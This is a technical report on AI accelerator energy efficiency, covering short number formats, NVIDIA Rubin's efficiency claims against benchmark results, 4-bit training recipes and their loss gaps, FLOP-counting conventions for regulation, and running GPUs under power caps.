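A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude, and a significand that holds its digits. To multiply two such numbers, a circuit adds their exponents and multiplies their significands. The multiplication takes more circuitry than the addition because, as in long multiplication on paper, the circuit must multiply every digit of one significand by every digit of the other. Two n-bit significands therefore need about n² one-bit products, plus the circuitry to add them up.

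| Format | Significand, including the implied leading bit | One-bit products |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 bits | 576 |
| BF16 | 8 bits | 64 |
| FP8 (the version with a 4-bit exponent) | 4 bits | 16 |
| NVFP4 | 2 bits | 4 |

By this count, each step from BF16 to FP8 to NVFP4 cuts the multiplier to a quarter of its size. Measured energy follows this square rule fairly well. In 2014, Mark Horowitz of Stanford University reported that, on a 45-nanometre process, an 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one uses 3.1. The ratio is about 15, close to the 16 expected from the square rule.

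The saving for a whole tensor core is smaller, because the circuit that adds up the products shrinks little. Adding thousands of products in a 4-bit format would lose most of them to rounding, so the hardware keeps the running totals in a longer format. NVFP4 also needs extra work to apply its scaling factors.

Shorter number formats also reduce the energy needed to move data. At the 3 picojoules per bit assumed earlier for memory traffic, fetching a BF16 number from HBM takes 48 picojoules and fetching an FP8 number takes 24. An NVFP4 number takes about 13.5 picojoules because it averages 4.5 bits, including its share of an 8-bit scaling factor used by every 16 values. NVIDIA gives nearly the same ratios for memory use: FP8 takes about 1.8 times as much space as NVFP4, and 16-bit numbers take up to 3.5 times as much.

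At Rubin's peak NVFP4 rate, one multiply-add uses about 0.13 picojoules, counting the whole chip's power. Fetching a single 4-bit number from memory takes as much energy as a hundred multiply-adds, so a chip can get near its peak efficiency only by using each number many times before fetching the next.

Ibarra and colleagues describe a Rubin inference mode that stores each weight (a number the model learned in training) as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values. The tensor core looks up the value and still multiplies in FP8. Storage falls to 3.125 bits per weight, and they expect this to save power because fewer bits move for each operation.

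### Dally's account of an earlier decade

NVIDIA had been shortening its number formats long before Rubin. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, its chief scientist, Bill Dally, showed that the company's peak inference speed per chip had grown about a thousandfold in ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. Dally divided the gain into four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
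| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 8 | 16 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nanometres to 5 | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

The factor of 16 for number format follows from applying the square rule to a fourfold reduction in length. Complex instructions save energy by reducing overhead. Fetching and decoding a simple multiply-add instruction and collecting its inputs took about 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic, which took 1.5 picojoules. A tensor core instruction starts an entire matrix multiplication, which spreads the overhead over many operations. Dally put the overhead for one such instruction at 16% of the energy of the arithmetic. Removing this remaining overhead would save at most about 14% of the total energy, so NVIDIA can't repeat the gain from complex instructions.

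Dally's thousandfold gain is in speed. Efficiency grew less because power also rose. The K20X did 3.9 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic at 235 watts, while the H100 does about 4,000 TFLOP/s in sparse 8-bit arithmetic at 700 watts. Operations per watt therefore rose about 340 times, or about 170 times without sparsity, which training doesn't use.

Only sparsity contributed less than manufacturing, which improved efficiency by a factor of 2.5 in ten years, a small gain by the standard of Moore's law. Similarly, the gain in operations per joule from Blackwell to Rubin came mainly from doubling the width for short formats rather than from the new manufacturing process.

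### Tokens per megawatt

NVIDIA claims efficiency gains for Rubin that are several times larger than any in the table. According to Hsiao, the company announced the tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt over the GB200 rack on 21 July 2026. In August, Koparkar (2026) wrote in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, on NVIDIA's blog, that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300. Rubin's dense 4-bit operations per watt are at most 1.8 times those of the GB300.

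The claims and the table are compatible because arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in inference. To generate each token, the accelerator has to read the weights that token uses from memory, and it can't start the next token until the previous one is finished. If each read of the weights serves only a few users, the tensor cores are idle most of the time.

Rubin has to use each weight it reads from memory for hundreds of tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. NVIDIA now lists a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second for the Rubin GPU in the NVL72 rack, less than the 22 it gives for eight-GPU servers. At 35 PFLOP/s, the chip can do about 1,800 operations for each byte it reads. A 4-bit weight takes up about half a byte and is used in two operations per token, so each weight has to be used for about 450 tokens per read before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the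 limit. The figure for the GB300 is almost the same. A large training run processes millions of tokens in each step, so it can reuse each weight this many times, but a service that has to answer quickly often can't.

Ibarra and colleagues analyse an inference test that the cloud company CoreWeave ran with DeepSeek R1. The model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs roughly 74 billion FLOP per token. At 300 tokens per second for each user, Rubin generated about 96,000 tokens per second per megawatt, and it processed eight input tokens for each one it generated. That comes to about 0.06 trillion FLOP per joule, less than 1% of Rubin's dense NVFP4 peak even after allowing for the rest of the site's power.

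A system's inference throughput therefore depends heavily on how fast each user wants an answer. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, describes a provisional result from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark for serving AI agents. The test used the Kimi K3 model and required at least 50 tokens per second for each user.

| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
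| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Queries at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

The ratio in the last row is 11, but the GB300 system was serving one query per GPU, close to the worst case for reusing weights, while Rubin was serving 32. With a looser speed requirement, the GB300 could have served more users, which would have lowered the ratio. Across three models, NVIDIA (2026) reports gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt.

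Ibarra and colleagues found a similar dependence in CoreWeave's data. Compared with a GB300 running July 2026 software, Rubin's throughput per megawatt was about 2 times as high at up to 100 tokens per second per user, about 4 times as high at 200, and 5.4 times as high at 300, the GB300's maximum speed. The tenfold figure appeared only in a comparison with a GB200 running 2025 software. The factor of 2 at ordinary speeds is close to the gain in memory bandwidth per watt, which is a factor of 1.5 to 1.9 by NVIDIA's figures for the rack.

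The choice of workload can raise the ratio further. NVIDIA measured the 30-fold gain on recorded coding sessions in which AI agents build up hundreds of thousands of tokens of context. Koparkar credits the gain partly to software that keeps earlier context in memory and sends each request to the GPUs that already hold it, so the system doesn't have to process that context again. This raises tokens per megawatt without adding any FLOP. A training run can't save work this way because it has to do the arithmetic for each new batch of data. According to Jon Peddie Research, another version of the tenfold claim is based on an internal NVIDIA workload with a 2-trillion-parameter model. In a tenfold comparison for eight-GPU servers, NVIDIA used sparse NVFP4 for Rubin and dense NVFP4 for the B200.

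### Measured gains in training

NVIDIA's claims for training are more modest. It projects on its product page that Rubin can train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 needs. Since each Rubin package draws 1.5 to 1.9 times as much power, that is 2.1 to 2.7 times as much training per watt of accelerator power. Even that looks optimistic, because a fourfold gain per GPU exceeds the 3.5-fold gain in peak speed, so Rubin would have to use a larger share of its peak than the GB200 does.

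The first benchmark results came out in November 2026, in version 6.1 of MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. NVIDIA (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300 on seven tasks, using equal numbers of GPUs. Rubin was about twice as fast on the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, which it trained in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 GPUs, compared with 8.03 minutes for the GB300. It was 1.6 times as fast on two smaller language models, 1.5 times as fast on fine-tuning and image generation, and 1.4 times as fast on reinforcement learning and a recommendation model.

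These are gains per GPU, and each Rubin GPU has a higher power rating than a GB300. Dividing by the ratio of the ratings gives 0.85 to 1.2 times as much training per watt as the GB300 if Rubin ran at 2,300 watts, and 1.1 to 1.5 times if it ran at 1,800 watts. The benchmark measures how long the runs take but not how much energy they use, so either GPU's actual draw may have differed from its rating. Rubin's software is also newer and has more room to improve. By these estimates, Rubin at full power trained some models less efficiently than the GB300, while NVIDIA reported a tenfold gain per watt in inference the same month.

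## How far 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic can carry a training run

Companies can train large models in 8-bit arithmetic with almost no loss of quality, and NVIDIA has trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic. The speed-up is smaller than the peak ratings suggest because part of every training step stays in 16 or 32 bits. A model trained in 4 bits also ends up slightly worse than one trained on the same data in 16 bits.

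### A mixed-precision training step

A language model consists mainly of linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a large table of weights. In every training step, the model predicts the next token at each position in a batch of text, and the loss measures how bad those predictions are. The GPUs then work backwards from the loss to compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each number would change the loss. A program called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

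Each linear layer needs three matrix multiplications per step:

- The forward multiplication combines the layer's input with its weights to produce its output.
- The input-gradient multiplication combines the gradient of that output with the weights and passes the result back to the previous layer.
- The weight-gradient multiplication combines the gradient of the output with the layer's input to find how the weights should change.

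Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each takes 2 FLOP per weight per token, so training takes about 6 in total. These multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a run and are the part that can move to FP8 or NVFP4.

NVIDIA's researchers describe the full sequence for a 4-bit run in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025):

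1. The optimizer keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format.
2. Before each multiplication, the GPU rounds both inputs to NVFP4.
3. The tensor cores multiply the 4-bit numbers, add up the products in FP32, and output the result in BF16 or FP32.
4. Between linear layers, the GPU works in BF16 or FP32. This includes attention, the part of the model in which each token draws on earlier ones.
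5. The weight gradients accumulate in FP32, and the optimizer applies them to the master copy.

The master copy needs a higher-precision format because one training step usually changes a weight by much less than the distance between neighbouring 4-bit values. A weight stored only in 4 bits would therefore rarely change. In FP32, the small changes add up until the weight rounds to the next 4-bit value.

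Attention is the largest piece of arithmetic still outside the 4-bit scheme. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) moves some of attention's matrix products to NVFP4 and keeps the most error-prone ones in BF16, but so far it has done this only in simulation on older GPUs.

### Keeping 4-bit rounding errors small

Apart from the sign, a 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. In NVFP4, each block of 16 numbers is divided by a shared scaling factor that maps the largest number in the block to 6. If the largest is 12, the factor is 2. A value of 4.4 in the same block becomes 2.2, rounds to 2, and becomes 4 when multiplied by the factor again. A value of 0.4 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero.

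MXFP4, an open industry format that AMD also uses, scales numbers in blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scaling factors. If the largest number in a block is just over 3, doubling it would exceed 6, the format's maximum, so the values 4 and 6 go unused.

Weights need a different block shape because the forward multiplication runs along the rows of the weight matrix and the input-gradient multiplication runs along its columns. Scaling rows and columns separately would produce two different rounded copies, so the gradients would be computed with slightly different weights from those that made the predictions. NVIDIA therefore scales weights in 16-by-16 blocks, which give the same rounded values in both directions.

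Rounding to the nearest value turns every gradient of 0.2 into zero, so thousands of small gradients that all point the same way are lost. Stochastic rounding instead rounds 0.2 up to 0.5 with 40% probability and down to 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.2. It also adds noise, which is why NVIDIA uses it only for gradients. Applying it to weights or to the data passing between layers made a 1.2-billion-parameter test model diverge, meaning that its loss rose sharply instead of falling.

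The last technique, the Hadamard transform, deals with outliers. One very large number in a block forces a large scaling factor, which pushes the other numbers towards zero. The transform is a rotation that spreads the outlier over its neighbours, so that (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). The GPU rotates both inputs of a multiplication in the same way, and the rotations cancel in the product. But the rotation also turns (4, 4, 4, 4) into (8, 0, 0, 0), so the recipe first flips some signs at random to make such patterns unlikely. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4 without the transform finished with a loss 6.5% above that of BF16 training. Adding the transform reduced the gap to 2.1%.

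Some layers still need more than 4 bits. NVIDIA keeps about the last 15% of the network in BF16, because training diverges when every linear layer is in NVFP4. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best published techniques, but their 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens with every layer in 4 bits.

### The experiments so far

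In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that FP8 works for training by using it for most of DeepSeek-V3's training run. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, leaving most parameters unused. In trial runs on smaller models, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

In a 2025 study, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in the 4-bit format NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The gap in loss stayed below 1% for most of the run and widened to just over 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate fell. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model scored 62.62%. The NVFP4 model was about 3 points worse at coding.

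NVIDIA has since used the method to train models it released. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a training run on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a larger model on 20 trillion.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Tokens | Training compute | Format | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | FP8 | under 0.25% to BF16, in smaller trials |
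| NVIDIA's 12B test model | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 0.7 × 10^24 | NVFP4 | just over 1.5% to FP8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | NVFP4 | no full comparison |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 | NVFP4 | under 0.4% to BF16, on short branches |
| Agrusa and colleagues, dense | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 0.05 × 10^24 | NVFP4 | under 1.2% to BF16 |
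| Agrusa and colleagues, mixture of experts | 30 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | 0.02 × 10^24 | NVFP4 | under 0.81% to BF16 |

The compute column applies the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

Ultra's small gap probably understates the harm from training in NVFP4. To measure the gap, NVIDIA continued the 4-bit model in BF16 from three points in the run, for 74 billion tokens each, and compared the losses. This captures the error that 4-bit rounding adds at that point in training. But because NVIDIA didn't train a second copy entirely in BF16, the comparison could miss lasting harm from the trillions of tokens trained in 4-bit before the switch.

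Ultra's training also diverged twice. The first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, occurred because NVIDIA had tried to save time by accumulating some gradients in BF16 instead of FP32, which lost small contributions. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and restoring FP32 fixed this. The second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching everything to BF16 didn't stop it, so 4-bit rounding at that point was not the immediate cause. But the weights had already been through mostly 4-bit training, and only a full BF16 run could show whether that mattered. NVIDIA avoided the divergence by shrinking the optimizer's steps early and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens.

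Super showed a subtler symptom, with weight gradients of exactly zero for 7% of its parameters by the end of training. In a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens, although the BF16 model reached a similar count later.

It's hard to say how far these results extend. NVIDIA estimated that training a frontier model in 2025 took tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP (10^24 FLOP), so Ultra's training run falls just short of that range. Small tests are a poor substitute for large ones here, since Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. At least one leading developer still computes in 8 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the expert weights to 4 bits late in training, to make the finished model cheaper to run, and then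 converting them back to FP8 for the multiplications. The rounding helps the model tolerate 4-bit weights but doesn't speed up the training arithmetic.

### From faster multiplications to a faster step

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is the factor by which it was sped up. Suppose matrix multiplications take 80% of a training step in FP8 and run twice as fast in NVFP4. The step then takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.6 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.67. If they ran four times as fast, the speed-up would be 2.5, and however fast they ran, it could not exceed 5. Utilisation falls because the peak has doubled while useful work per second has risen only 1.67 times. A run at 40% of peak in FP8 would be at 33% in NVFP4.

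NVIDIA's benchmark results show the same effect. For the MLPerf Training round of November 2025, NVIDIA moved the attention products of an 8-billion-parameter model from BF16 to FP8. The attention code ran up to 1.3 times as fast, but the whole run sped up by only 5%, which implies the attention code took about a fifth of the time. In the same round, NVFP4 and better software together raised the speed per Blackwell GPU by 42% on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. NVIDIA doesn't separate the two causes, so the gain from NVFP4 alone was probably smaller than 42%.

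The layers left in BF16 matter more on Rubin than on Blackwell, because Rubin is 8.75 times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16. The table shows the average peak speed when 15% of the matrix arithmetic stays in a longer format.

| Format of the matrix arithmetic | GB200, PFLOP/s | GB300, PFLOP/s | Rubin, PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All BF16 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| All FP8 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 85% NVFP4, 15% BF16 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
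| 85% NVFP4, 15% FP8 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 30.4 |

On Rubin, the 15% in BF16 would take longer than the 85% in NVFP4, and the mixture would be slightly slower than using FP8 throughout. FP8 runs usually keep a few BF16 layers too, so the two would be about equally fast. To gain much from Rubin's 4-bit speed, a developer has to move the sensitive layers to FP8. NVIDIA recommends either BF16 or an 8-bit format for them in its 2025 study, but its long runs have mostly used BF16.

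### The cost of the loss gap

A 4-bit run can make up for its higher loss by training on more tokens, but this uses up part of the time it saved. In the example, the speed-up of 1.67 falls to 1.59 with 5% more tokens, to 1.39 with 20% more, and disappears with 67% more.

Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD (2026) found in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* that their 20-billion-parameter model needed 20% more steps in MXFP4 than in BF16 to reach the same loss. Some weights were flickering between two neighbouring 4-bit values, and periodically resetting those weights cut the excess to 5%. The team checked the loss only every 768 steps, and 5% is exactly one such interval, so the true excess could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%. The runs were also very short, at around 2 billion tokens.

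Longer runs suggest a larger token penalty for 4-bit training. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both 4-bit formats, the loss gap to BF16 was about 2.5% with MXFP4 and 1.5% with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, so closing one percentage point of the gap took about 36% more data. At that rate, closing the remaining 1.2% gap that Agrusa and colleagues reached with a similar model would take about 45% more tokens, and closing Ultra's gap of 0.3 to 0.4% would take 10 to 13% more. The estimate for Ultra is probably too low, because loss falls more slowly late in a long run.

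A remedy that takes less computing time is to finish the run in a format with more bits. NVIDIA found that using BF16 for only the forward multiplications in the last 18% of training, about 6% of the arithmetic, cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. At Rubin's peak rates, doing that 6% in BF16 would lengthen the total time for matrix multiplication by 46%, while doing it in FP8 would add only 6%. However, FP8 may not narrow the gap as much.

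Some developers may not need to close the gap. NVIDIA tried switching Super to an 8-bit format for 1.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved but scores on practical tasks didn't, so NVIDIA trained the released model in NVFP4 to the end. However, these scores are too noisy to rule out a small deficit. When Agrusa and colleagues repeated the same training run three times, the MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6% for one model and 10% for the other.

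### NVIDIA's projection for a 10-trillion-parameter model

NVIDIA projects that training a mixture-of-experts model on 100 trillion tokens in one month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs. Including its share of the rack's other equipment, each Rubin GPU needs about 3.15 kilowatts and each GB200 GPU about 1.8.

Suppose the job takes 100,000 GB200 GPUs. Their racks would draw 180 megawatts and use about 130 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. The 25,000 Rubin GPUs would draw 79 megawatts and use 57 gigawatt-hours. Rubin would therefore use less than half the energy, and a site with a fixed power supply could do about 2.3 times as much training with it.

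The fourfold gain per GPU looked optimistic next to a 3.5-fold rise in peak speed, but that comparison assumes the same number format on both systems, and NVIDIA doesn't state the format for either. If the GB200 figure assumes FP8 and the Rubin figure assumes NVFP4, peak speed rises sevenfold and a fourfold gain is easy to reach, but part of that gain would come from switching to NVFP4, which Blackwell owners can also do. An NVIDIA datasheet repeats the factor of 4 for eight-GPU servers training DeepSeek-R1, where the older chip is the slower B200 and the ratio of peak NVFP4 speeds is 3.9.

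Benchmarks suggest a somewhat smaller gain. In the MLPerf round of June 2026, the GB300 was up to 60% faster than the GB200, according to Wccftech. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits faster NVFP4 arithmetic, larger memory and a higher power limit. In the November round, Rubin was 1.94 times as fast as the GB300 on DeepSeek-V3. Multiplying the two speedups gives at most about 3.1 times the GB200's speed per GPU, or 1.8 times as much training for the same rack power. These results don't refute the projection, because the two rounds used different software and runs of a few minutes are a weak guide to a month of training.

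### Counting 4-bit operations

Whether an NVFP4 operation counts as one FLOP is a matter of convention. The simplest convention is to count every operation as one FLOP, whatever its format. Training compute then depends only on the size of the model and the number of tokens, so anyone who knows both can estimate it without knowing the hardware. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach in its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which does not distinguish between formats.

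The objection to counting 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally is that training compute is mainly useful for predicting how good a model will be, and each operation in a 4-bit run improves the model slightly less. By this argument, a 4-bit total should be converted to the amount of 16-bit compute that would reach the same loss. The conversion rate is hard to determine because it varies with the training recipe, the model and the length of the run.

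Weighting operations by their number of bits avoids that difficulty. United States export controls on chips do this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the format. An NVFP4 operation then counts as a quarter of a BF16 one, and Nemotron 3 Ultra's 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP would count as about 1.7 × 10^24 if all of it were in 4 bits. This weighting may be reasonable for comparing chips, but it discounts 4-bit training far too much. It implies that a 4-bit run needs four times as many operations to match a 16-bit one, whereas the loss gaps above imply 10 to 45% more, which would make an NVFP4 operation worth about 0.7 to 0.9 of a BF16 operation.

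The formula for a site's training compute follows the first convention and gives a plain count of operations. Multiplying that count by 0.7 to 0.9 makes it comparable with older BF16 runs.

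## Running accelerators below their rated power

An accelerator usually does the most work per joule well below its maximum power, because the last few hundred watts add little speed. Meta runs a 150-megawatt cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs at 1,020 watts each instead of the full 1,200 (Ardestani, Piga et al., *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, 2026). Each GPU is slightly slower, but the site can power more of them.

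### Why efficiency peaks below full power

An operator can set a maximum clock speed or a power cap. Under a power cap, the chip slows its clock whenever it would otherwise exceed the limit. In both cases the hardware sets the voltage to suit the clock speed.

*Going green* (2022) found that the voltage of NVIDIA GPUs stayed flat up to a clock speed the study calls the ridge point, and rose with the clock above it. Dynamic power depends on the clock and on the square of the voltage, so extra speed takes little additional power below the ridge point and a lot above it.

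A chip also draws some power however fast it runs. In *Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026), this static power accounted for 20% of the energy used to train a small language model on 16 of NVIDIA's older A100 GPUs. At a slower clock, each operation takes longer and so uses more static energy. Efficiency therefore rises with clock speed at least up to the ridge point and starts to fall somewhere above it. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) fitted a similar two-part curve to H100 measurements and found that the most efficient clock speed can't lie below the bend in the curve.

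For a worked example, take a chip that draws 1,000 watts, of which 200 are fixed and 800 dynamic. Suppose that its speed is proportional to its clock, and that a 10% cut in the clock lets the voltage fall by 10% too:

- Dynamic power: 800 × 0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 583 watts
- Total power: 583 + 200 = 783 watts, or 22% less
- Speed: 10% less
- FLOP per joule: 0.9 ÷ 0.783 ≈ 1.15, or 15% more

If the voltage is already at its floor, the same cut saves only 80 watts, and FLOP per joule falls by 2%.

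The result also depends on what other power use the operator counts. Suppose each GPU needs another 500 watts for its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. The 10% cut then lowers the total from 1,500 watts to 1,283 and raises efficiency by only 5%. If voltage stayed proportional to clock all the way down, the best clock would be half the maximum for the chip alone, but about three-quarters for the whole system. NVIDIA's *Energy Efficiency GTC* (2024), a set of conference slides, advises operators to tune for the server and data centre as a whole for this reason.

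### Rubin's Max-P and Max-Q settings

Rubin has two software power settings. NVIDIA intends Max-P (2,300 watts) to give the highest speed and Max-Q (1,800 watts) the best performance per watt. Chu and colleagues report that Max-P raises the power of a whole rack by 20% but raises performance by much less. They add that several large cloud companies and AI labs already run earlier GPUs below full power.

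The 20% figure is consistent with NVIDIA's rating of 227 kilowatts for the Vera Rubin rack under Max-P. Subtracting 500 watts for each of the rack's 72 GPUs leaves 191 kilowatts, so Max-P raises rack power by 19%.

Neither source gives the difference in speed, but the worked example allows a rough estimate. If the example is scaled up to 2,300 watts, slowing the clock by 10% reduces the chip's power draw to almost exactly 1,800 watts. Max-P would then be about 11% faster than Max-Q. A site with fixed power could run 19% more racks under Max-Q, each at 90% of the speed, and do about 7% more work. Rubin's dense NVFP4 efficiency at 1,800 watts would be 17.5 TFLOP/s per watt, near the middle of the range of 15.2 to 19.4 derived earlier from peak ratings. This estimate uses the A100's fixed share of power and assumes that Rubin can hold its top clock at 2,300 watts.

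### Measured power-cap curves

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) tested three accelerators under power limits from 200 watts upwards: the H100, the H200 (a Hopper GPU with larger and faster memory) and AMD's MI300X. The workloads were training two image classifiers and an image generator, and both training and running Llama 3 8B, a small language model. The study defines efficiency as:

**efficiency = throughput ÷ (GPU power + 100 W ÷ number of GPUs)**

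Throughput is in images or tokens per second. The 100 watts is an estimate of the fixed power drawn by the rest of the server, or 25 watts per GPU in a four-GPU server.

Every accelerator's efficiency rose to a peak and then fell as its power limit increased. The H100 was most efficient at 300 watts for three workloads and at 400 watts for the other two, including language-model training. The H200 was most efficient at 400 watts for most workloads and at 500 watts for language-model training. The MI300X was the least efficient, but its efficiency fell the least at high power. Its results at low power are unreliable because limits below 400 watts had no effect on it.

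In language-model training, the H100 kept 82% of its full speed when limited to 400 watts, 57% of its rated power. The next table shows the same workload on the H200. The efficiency columns assume that each GPU draws exactly its limit. The last one assumes 400 watts per GPU for everything except the GPU, instead of the study's 25 watts. Meta's rack budget allows about 400 watts per H100 for this.

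| Power limit | Tokens per second | Share of full speed | Tokens per joule, 25 W overhead | Tokens per joule, 400 W overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 W | 8,915 | 26% | 39.6 | 14.9 |
| 300 W | 14,245 | 42% | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| 400 W | 22,286 | 65% | 52.4 | 27.9 |
| 500 W | 28,339 | 83% | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| 600 W | 31,587 | 93% | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| 700 W | 34,107 | 100% | 47.0 | 31.0 |

With the study's small overhead, a 500-watt cap gives 15% more tokens per joule than full power. With the larger overhead, efficiency varies by only 2% between 500 and 700 watts, so capping the H200 would bring almost no gain. The H100 would still gain about 13% at 400 watts.

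The H200 needs more power because its memory uses a larger share of any power cap. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory used about 125 watts on the H100 and 220 on the H200 in a test that mostly moved data. Under a tight cap, the H200 therefore has less power left for arithmetic. In a test dominated by matrix multiplication, each extra 100 watts between 500 and 700 watts raised speed by only about 10%.

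### Power caps in large training runs

Meta had to choose a power limit for its GB200 cluster before it had the chips, so it simulated large pre-training runs (the main stage of training a language model) at several limits. Every simulation had the same power budget and used as many GPUs as that budget allowed.

| Limit per GPU | Speed per GPU | Throughput of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
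| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

The loss at 1,000 watts is small because only part of a training step depends on the GPU's power. Memory bandwidth was the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200, though it dropped by 15% at 800. Communication between GPUs hardly depends on the power limit. Meta planned to limit each GPU to 960 watts. Once the cluster was running, measurements showed spare power in the budget, so Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which made the GPUs 2 to 3% faster.

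NVIDIA's software profiles for the B200 change settings besides the compute clock, such as the memory clock and the power of the cache and links. According to NVIDIA's *Optimize Data Center Efficiency for AI and HPC Workloads with Power Profiles*, the training profile reduces the data centre's power by 5% and speed by 1%. A power-limited site could use the saving to do about 4% more training. NVIDIA reports that lowering the compute clock alone reduces speed by 10% for the same 5% power saving, so such a site would do less training overall. That is a much larger slowdown for the power saved than in Meta's simulations, and NVIDIA doesn't give the clock settings it used.

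The savings can be larger in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and then trains on the scored results. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, ran the two stages on separate groups of H100s, so each group spent time waiting for the other. Lowering the clock speeds cut GPU energy per training token by 24 to 28% and throughput by at most 1.3%. When the stages took turns on the same GPUs, the saving was 5 to 12%. At the lowest clock speeds, the longer running time cancelled much of the saving. A pre-training run has less waiting time to exploit.

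Finer control could save more in ordinary training as well. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) searched for the best clock speeds for each kernel, a single GPU operation such as one matrix multiplication. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a consumer GPU, this cut energy use by 14.6% with a 0.6% slowdown, while using one setting for each forward or backward pass saved 2% with no slowdown. However, the study measured kernels one at a time. Its GPU took more than 100 milliseconds to change clock speeds, much longer than a typical kernel runs, so training runs can't use the method until GPUs switch faster.

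A power cap has no effect on a job that never reaches it. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) found that training a large vision transformer, which consists mostly of big matrix multiplications, drew 92 to 93% of rated power on the B200 and B300. Training ResNet-50, an older image classifier made of many small operations, drew 58% on the B200 and 46% on the B300. A site that reserves full power for every GPU leaves the difference unused during jobs like ResNet-50.

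### Sharing power between racks

NVIDIA's MaxLPS is a method for using this reserved but idle power. The name stands for "Maximum Land Power Shell", after the land, electricity supply and building that limit a site. Instead of giving each rack a fixed allowance large enough for its peak, the operator gives a group of racks a shared budget. NVIDIA's Dynamic Power Software then repeats these steps every few seconds:

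1. It reads the power draw of the GPUs, the racks and the whole group.
2. It finds racks that are using less than their current allocation.
3. It lowers the limits there and raises them for GPUs that can use more.
4. It checks that the group's total is still within the budget.

This loop is too slow for spikes that last milliseconds, so the site still relies on hardware and electrical protection for those. In an NVIDIA example, fixed allowances leave 170 of 540 kilowatts unused, and sharing frees enough of that power for one more rack.

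The other main part of MaxLPS is cooling with liquid that enters the racks at 45°C. Outside air can cool liquid this warm without chillers for more of the year, and the operator can use the power saved for GPUs. The benefit depends on climate. NVIDIA expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona would need it for much of the year.

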